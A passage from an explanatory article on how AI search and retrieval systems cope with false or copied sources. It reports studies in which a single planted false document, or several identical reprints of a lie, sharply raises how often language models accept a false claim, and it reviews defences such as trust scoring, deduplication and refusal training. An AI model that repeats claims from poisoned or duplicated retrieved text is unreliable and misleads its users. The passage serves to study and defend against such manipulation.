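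On one set of questions that require several facts, an ordinary RAG system using Llama3-8B answered 49.9% correctly, but only 19.3% with one false document added per question. ReliableRAG reached 53.4% when given ideal credibility scores. With model-generated scores, it reached 40.3%, barely better than the 38.6% from simply excluding documents with low scores.

Most of the remaining difficulty is therefore in producing good scores. The rating model judges each statement in isolation, so it must rely largely on what it learned in training. It may recognise a false claim about Albert Einstein's Nobel Prize, but it has no basis for judging a departure time from Brenholm.

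Comparing documents with one another doesn't require that knowledge. Li and Chen (2026), in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use a model to find which documents support or contradict each other, then give each document a trust score between 0 and 1. The program looks for scores that minimise a total penalty. For each pair, the penalty is:

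- (score A − score B)² if the documents agree
- (score A + score B − 1)² if they contradict each other

The hotel's page and the ferry timetable contradict each other. The penalty is zero if the hotel's page scores 0 and the timetable scores 1, but it is also zero if the scores are reversed, so the comparison reveals a conflict without showing which side is right. Li and Chen therefore add feedback from people. If a traveller reports that the timetable was correct, its score rises, and the scores of the hotel's page and any page that agrees with it fall.

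With feedback on 30% of the documents, the share of factual documents among the top five rose from 38–57% to 77–96%. However, the researchers simulated the feedback. On two of the three question sets, they also assigned the documents to invented publishers, none of which had both true and false documents, a hint that wouldn't be available on the web. Without this hint, the share in a test on those two sets fell from 92% to 79%, still well above the 51% for ordinary retrieval.

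### Why ten copies are not ten confirmations

Comparing sources is most persuasive when many of them agree, but their agreement is weak evidence if they all copied the same text. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and a reporter who investigates is twice as likely to confirm it if it is true as if it is false. If ten reporters investigate separately and all confirm it, the odds that it is true rise to 1,024 to 1. If one reporter confirms it and nine websites copy the article, the odds are only 2 to 1. Ten copies of a company's press release may be even weaker evidence, because the company would have published it even if the claim were false.

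Copying is common in ordinary news. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 had a near-copy at another outlet. Many of these copies came from news agencies, and others from newspapers with the same owner.

The researchers then tested how copies of a report affect language models that judge whether a claim is true. When Llama 3.2 saw one report of a false claim about an invented person, it accepted the claim 6% of the time. When it saw three identical reports from different outlets, it accepted the claim 71% of the time. For phi4, another open model, the rate rose from 21% to 90%. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted the claim 93% of the time after a single report, which left little room for copies to raise the rate.

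Schuster and colleagues found that even one source can produce this effect if its claim is repeated. When a social media user's claim appeared twice, all 13 models came to favour it over a government agency's. But when two users' names appeared above a single copy of the claim, the models still favoured the agency's, so repeating the text mattered more than the number of people behind it.

One remedy is to show the model a single report from each group of copies. In a simulation by Metales and colleagues, this lowered four models' acceptance of copied lies by 10 to 24 percentage points, and their acceptance of true claims by at most about 4 points. This works only if the system recognises the copies. A program that compares wording found 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that a language model had reworded. A second program, which looks for names and figures missing from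 the earlier report, caught 91% of one model's rewrites but only 17% of articles in which journalists had rewritten the same source, because journalists usually add details of their own. Neither program detects when two outlets have agreed in advance to tell the same lie.

Another approach is to ask directly where each source got its information. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) instructs a model to group sources by "evidence root", the place where their support for a claim ultimately comes from. Reposts of one press release share a root, while two reporters who gather facts separately at the same event have different roots.

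Asking several AI models does not replace finding several sources. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) had models from three companies vote on answers and found that their errors were not independent, because they all read the same retrieved text. If that text comes from the hotel, all three models may agree on the hotel's time of 20:00.

### Refusing to answer or reporting disagreement

When the evidence is missing or contradictory, a system can decline to answer. *ERA* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to do this when neither its memory nor the retrieved passages contain the answer. The training penalizes even a correct answer then, because the model could only have guessed it.

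During training, the program makes two estimates of whether there is support for an answer, one from the question alone and one from the question with the retrieved passages. Each estimate divides a total of 1 between "supported", "unsupported" and "uncertain". The program then calculates how strongly the two conflict:

conflict = (memory supported × passages unsupported) + (memory unsupported × passages supported)

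If the model's memory gives 0.8 to "supported" and 0.1 to "unsupported", and the passages give the reverse, the conflict is 0.64 + 0.01 = 0.65. If memory instead gives 0.1 to each and leaves 0.8 as uncertain, the conflict is only 0.09. Training puts extra weight on examples with strong conflict. This measure compares the passages with the model's memory, not with each other, so it offers little help with a false page on a subject missing from the model's memory.

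Refusal also leaves some answerable questions unanswered. A version based on Llama3.1-8B refused 76% of the questions it should have refused, but about half of its refusals were on questions it could have answered from memory or the passages. It correctly answered 54% of the answerable questions, and 68% of the answers it gave were right. Stricter methods can avoid nearly all errors by answering almost nothing. One method that Shin and colleagues used for comparison made no mistakes in the answers it gave, but answered only 1.4% of the answerable questions.

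Models don't reliably refuse to answer on their own when sources conflict. Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered" to questions where nothing in the material showed which of two conflicting facts was right. Most of the 13 models still gave this option a low probability, and for seven of them it was under 3%.

An answer that reports the disagreement can be more useful than a refusal. If it reads, "The hotel gives 20:00, but the ferry company's timetable gives 21:30," the visitor can see at once which source to believe. Abbas and colleagues found this behaviour by accident when they altered their passages. In about a quarter of its answers, the largest model they tested gave both the altered value and the one it had learned in training, and added that the source appeared to be wrong. The smaller models almost never did this.

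If AI search reports every disagreement, it can make a settled fact look disputed, which may benefit a company that can't get a false claim accepted. The answer therefore needs to show who is on each side and whether the sources on one side are copies of each other.

### Showing readers who published the source

Readers could do some of this weighing themselves if an answer showed who published each source, when, and what the publisher stood to gain. Nearly all AI search answers already have links that lead to this information, but few people open them. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*. When a results page had an AI Overview, people clicked a source cited in it on about 1% of visits and an ordinary search result on 8%. When there was no overview, they clicked an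 ordinary result on 15% of visits.

The 1% may be slightly low, because Chapekis and colleagues counted only the first three links in each overview. The study was also observational, so the overviews may not have caused the whole difference in clicks on ordinary results, though the difference remained after the researchers controlled for the type of question and each person's habits.

Links can affect readers who never open them. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) cites a large experiment in which links and citations made people trust AI answers more, even when the citations were wrong or invented. The quality of the source seems to matter much less to readers. In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, Yang (2025) examined more than 24,000 conversations in which people compared AI search answers. The quality of the cited news sources had no significant effect on which answers people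 preferred. They may not have noticed the sources or may not have cared about them.

Some sources are also harder to check than others. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) points out that a reader can search a web page for a claim in seconds, but may have to watch much of a long video to find it.

These findings suggest that a label should appear in the answer itself, next to the claim, such as "according to Pylon, which sells this software" or "from a 2006 article". The studies looked at ordinary links and citations, so they don't show whether such labels would work. Labels would be most useful for marketing and outdated pages. But a label could make a fabricated claim more convincing by attaching a hospital's name and a recent date to a sentence the hospital never published.

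### Diagnosing a wrong answer

A reader who doubts an answer can work through four steps:

1. **Open the source.** If the link doesn't work, the model may have invented it, or the publisher may have moved or deleted the page.
2. **See whether it says this.** Find the claim and read the text around it. If it isn't there, the citation doesn't support the answer, and the model may have fabricated the claim.
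3. **Ask who wrote it and why.** If the publisher benefits from the claim, look for a source that didn't get its information from the publisher.
4. **Ask for whom and when it holds.** Look for a date, a place, a version or a type of person that the answer left out.

For example, a woman in the invented town of Eskdorf asks an AI search tool whether she needs a permit for a wood stove. It answers, "You don't need a permit for a stove under 8 kW." The link works and leads to a guide to the town's rules. She searches the page for "8 kW" and finds the same sentence, so the model didn't make it up.

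The guide's publisher is Varmo, a shop that sells mostly 7 kW stoves and would lose customers if they expected paperwork. Two other stove shops say the same thing in almost the same words, so she doesn't count them as confirmation. She looks up the town's building rules instead. They do exempt stoves under 8 kW, but only in detached houses, and hers is terraced.

The answer is conditionally correct, because it is right for a neighbour in a detached house but wrong for her. A claim checker would have passed it, because Varmo's page left out the condition. The system could have caught the problem by comparing the page with the building rules or by asking what kind of house she lived in. If the page had not mentioned 8 kW, she would have stopped at the second step, and a claim checker would have been the right remedy. If the town required a permit for every stove, the answer would have been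 wrong for everyone, and the system would have needed a better source than Varmo.
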